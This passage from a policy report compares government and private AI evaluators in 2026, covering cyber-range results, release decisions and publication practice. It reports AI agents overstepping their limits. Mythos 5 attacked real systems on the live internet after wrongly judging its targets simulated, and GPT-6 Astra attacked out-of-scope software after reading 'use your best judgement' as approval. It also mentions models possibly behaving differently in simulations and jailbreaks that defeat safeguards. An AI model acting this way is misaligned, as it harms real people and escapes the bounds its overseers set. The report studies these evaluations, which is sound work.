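METR cannot impose fines, which probably makes companies more willing to show it unflattering documents. The evidence for this is indirect, because Anthropic and OpenAI had other reasons to be open in 2026. Both were under public pressure after the break-ins, and Anthropic was preparing to go public.

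Private American evaluators largely escaped the restrictions on foreigners. But the export order of June 2026 covered foreign nationals wherever they worked, so it would also have barred METR's foreign staff from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It would have put an evaluator incorporated in Britain in the same position as UK AISI.

METR also kept its ability to publish in a year when the US centre lost it. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the month the White House halted the centre's series of public assessments, and has continued to publish since. A company can censor part of a private evaluator's report, but that is a smaller restriction than halting the whole series.

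### Why the comparison is not clean

Companies choose which private evaluators to let in, so the table shows organisations that developers already trusted and leaves out any that asked for access and didn't get it. METR is also exceptional among private evaluators. SecureBio, by contrast, needs Anthropic's approval to publish, which gives it much less freedom than UK AISI had when it reported on Mythos Preview. Comparing METR with the average government institute would therefore exaggerate what private status brings. Comparing UK AISI with a small non-profit would likewise exaggerate the value of being a state body.

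Private evaluators disclose more about their access than government bodies do, which can make their access look better by comparison. METR describes its access at length because its credibility depends on it, while ministers decline to say which models UK AISI is testing. Some of the dashes in the table may therefore represent very generous arrangements that have not been disclosed. The best-documented private cases also come mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI, so they are weak evidence of how Google, Meta or xAI would treat the same organisations.

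Government and private evaluators are not fully separate. Tom's Hardware lists UK AISI among METR's donors, which would mean that the British government helps fund a private evaluator that people compare with its own institute. A developer may also let METR study its internal risks because government testers already cover weapons and hacking, or the reverse, so each group's access might be different if the other did not exist.

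## What government testing has changed

A government test can reveal something new about a model, lead the developer to repair a safeguard, change when or how the developer releases the model, or inform the public. UK AISI has by far the fullest record of these effects. The White House halted the US centre's publications in June 2026, and the AI Office had announced no model evaluation by December.

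### How well models attack networks

AISI measures models' hacking skill partly with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must break into. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker who used more tokens might get further. But the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could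 not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Ten attempts can show that a model can do something, but they are too few to rank models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and a difference of one success could easily be luck. Scores on AISI's shorter hacking tasks also shift. In April, AISI gave Mythos Preview a score of 73% on the expert-level tasks. But when AISI compared it with GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%.

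In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. The model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 (ARY News, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). No model had solved Cooling Tower before. Only testers with continuing access could have noticed this improvement about a month after the first announcement.

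AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted route in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security puts the model's median run at 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra also solved the range in every run it completed, but took longer and cost more, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

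The range was harder than The Last Ones but easier than many real targets. No people or AI systems responded to the attack, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But the result shows how quickly a government's tests can become outdated, even when it has skilled staff and early access.

### A test that reached real people

AISI also found by accident that agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of the July 2026 hacking exercise. The target was a simulated network, but AISI had left internet access open so that the agents could download tools.

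Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. AISI had given the agents the internet access they used, so they did not break out of a secure environment.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert.

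The institute partly blamed its own set-up for what happened. Errors in some prompts made the task appear to have no permitted solution. AISI told the agents which simulated networks they could attack but gave them no instructions about using the open internet, and it had no monitoring designed to catch misbehaviour during the test. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

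Poor set-up cannot explain every case, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports that when Anthropic restarted the model from one point in the original record, it began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

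Private testers had similar trouble. The misconfiguration at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, also affected OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models broke into a real website that had the same address as the fictional target. The danger therefore comes from testing capable agents without adequate containment, whoever runs the test.

AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a run. It had scanned about 40,000 old test records by August, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. OpenAI said it would review how it assesses testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. If developers become stricter, evaluators may lose some of the access that makes their tests informative. Four weeks after AISI disclosed the incident,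 Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos 5.1 without explaining why. The incident may have contributed to that decision, although Anthropic continued to investigate it with AISI until October.

### Attacks that nobody requested

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber filters off and on a simulated internet so that the model could not reach real people. Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

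Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to specify what was in scope, Astra occasionally carried out a complete attack.

These percentages count completed attacks, so part of the gap between Astra and the older models may reflect greater skill rather than willingness. Astra may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. AISI considers this possibility the main limitation of its results. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because Mythos 5 also called its targets simulated when they were real.

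OpenAI's own results pointed the other way. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* says OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The two organisations used different tests, so both sets of figures may be correct. But someone who saw only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that Astra was much better at staying within its instructions. An outside tester can correct that impression, which is a good reason to have one.

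AISI's 2026 tests were all black-box tests in Charnock and colleagues' terms, meaning that none required access to a model's internals. AISI did need access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public, and to model versions with safeguards switched off for Zero Energy and the Astra simulation. A government can therefore learn a good deal without the deeper access that developers are most reluctant to give.

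### Repaired safeguards

The best-documented effect of government testing on developers is that they fix the weaknesses it finds. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both confirmed that they had fixed weaknesses found by British and American testers. These fixes can carry over to later models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes checks that Astra resists jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. If those jailbreaks include AISI's, OpenAI will keep checking for weaknesses that the institute found in older models.

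The repairs have not made the safeguards secure. In December 2025 the government said that protections were improving but that testers could still get past every system's safeguards in some way (UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). Two months later AISI announced an automated attack that worked against the best-defended systems.

A model's tendency to attack things it should leave alone is harder to correct than a flaw in a filter. AISI suggested that developers might need to contain and monitor Astra as well as filter its requests. OpenAI launched the model with monitoring for misbehaviour whenever it uses tools, but AISI's test was not clearly the reason. OpenAI had already built a similar system for internal use and said the new one grew out of that experience.

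### Release decisions

By December 2026, no government or developer had published a clear case in which a government test delayed, narrowed or stopped the release of a frontier model, though a few cases came close.

American officials delayed GPT-5.6 and cut off foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that summer, but published no test results to explain either decision. The US testing centre's role in the export order remains uncertain.

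A weaker source, the blog post *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), claims that the US government helped write the access programme for Mythos 5.1's biology capabilities. If so, officials helped decide who could use those capabilities, but this would not show that they restricted access because of a test result.

Anthropic had already restricted Mythos Preview when it announced the model, so the published results from Britain's AISI cannot have caused the restriction. AISI's unpublished results might have contributed, but Anthropic attributed the decision to its own fears about the model's hacking skills.

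GPT-6 Astra is a more informative case. Socket reports that the system card OpenAI published at launch described the unrequested attacks found in independent tests. OpenAI therefore knew about the problem when it released Astra, and the worrying government result was not enough to stop the release. This does not show that OpenAI ignored the finding, because customers received the model with filters that AISI had switched off for its tests, and AISI said that OpenAI's standard safeguards were designed to block this behaviour.

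OpenAI took more drastic action in response to its own tests. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links that decision to the kind of behaviour AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra. AISI's findings may have encouraged OpenAI to look for the problem in the next model, but the resemblance alone does not show that they did.

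A clearer example comes from a private evaluator, Apollo Research, which advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. But outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have released that version if Apollo had not tested it.

The lack of a similar British or American example is weaker evidence because delays are hard to see. Developers often keep launch dates private, so a company could postpone a model for two weeks after a bad test without anyone outside noticing. If it fixed the fault before the planned launch, it would not need a delay. AISI also does not pass or fail models, so outsiders have no verdict to compare with the company's decision. The government claims that AISI's findings help companies take account of risk when they deploy models (UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*). That may well be true, but demonstrating it would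 require a named model whose deployment plan changed because of the findings.

The lack of public reports is still some evidence that government testing has not had large effects on many releases. Such effects would probably have become public by now, because ministers would benefit from announcing that a British test had prevented a dangerous launch, and OpenAI has shown that it will disclose some pauses. Small changes to a launch date or to the list of first customers could easily remain secret.

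Developers also do not treat a government test as a condition of release. Anthropic supplied Mythos 5.1 to its American partners even though AISI had not tested it. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute dependent on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth", according to TNW. He is right that AISI cannot stop a release, but its record of repairs shows that testing can be useful without that power.

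### What the public learns

UK AISI decides which results to publish, but the terms of its access agreements are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer may delete a passage or only check it for confidential material. METR's published terms with Anthropic are clearer on this point.

Developers get some warning before AISI publishes. On 3 August, AISI told OpenAI about its model's part in the July incident, and both organisations published their accounts the next day. AISI and Anthropic also published on the same day in October, each with its own analysis of Mythos 5's conduct. Neither company stopped AISI from publishing unflattering results about its model, though outsiders would not see any results that a developer did suppress.

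AISI has become more specific over time. In May 2024 it published results for five models under colours such as Red and Purple instead of their names, as a copy of its May 2024 update shows. It now names models and gives success rates. AISI's list of posts and the December announcement include these public results for named models whose weights the public cannot download:

| Published | Model | Did AISI test it before release? |
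|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes, with the US institute |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | Yes, with the US institute |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | Yes for Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Anthropic kept it from the public |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Unclear |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Yes |
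| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes |

OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*).

At least six models that AISI tested before release therefore appear in its own public results. Werner (2025) reports in *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* that AISI had evaluated more than 30 systems by December 2025. The share of pre-release tests with a public report can't be calculated from that total, because AISI also tests models already on the market. But only two single-model reports on pre-release tests had appeared by then, so most of the institute's work evidently reached the public in combined reports, in developers' documents or not at all.

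When a developer publishes results in its own document, it influences how many people notice them. Socket criticised OpenAI for leaving the independent findings out of its launch announcement for Astra and including them only in the much longer system card. AISI's own post came 25 days after the launch. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the gap was about two weeks. People who rely on AISI's posts may therefore learn about a model's faults only after they have started using it.

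Safety bodies can get around some restrictions by publishing through a partner. In July 2026, while the US centre's publications were halted, AISI published the two bodies' joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on its website. They found that Kimi K3 was less skilled at hacking than the leading closed American models.

The December results led the National Cyber Security Centre to warn publicly that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, urged organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and take old systems offline if they could not protect them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He said that these measures were not new but had become more urgent, and that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected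 organisation. The prime minister had already received the results when, on 30 November, he called for a clear line to keep people in control of AI.
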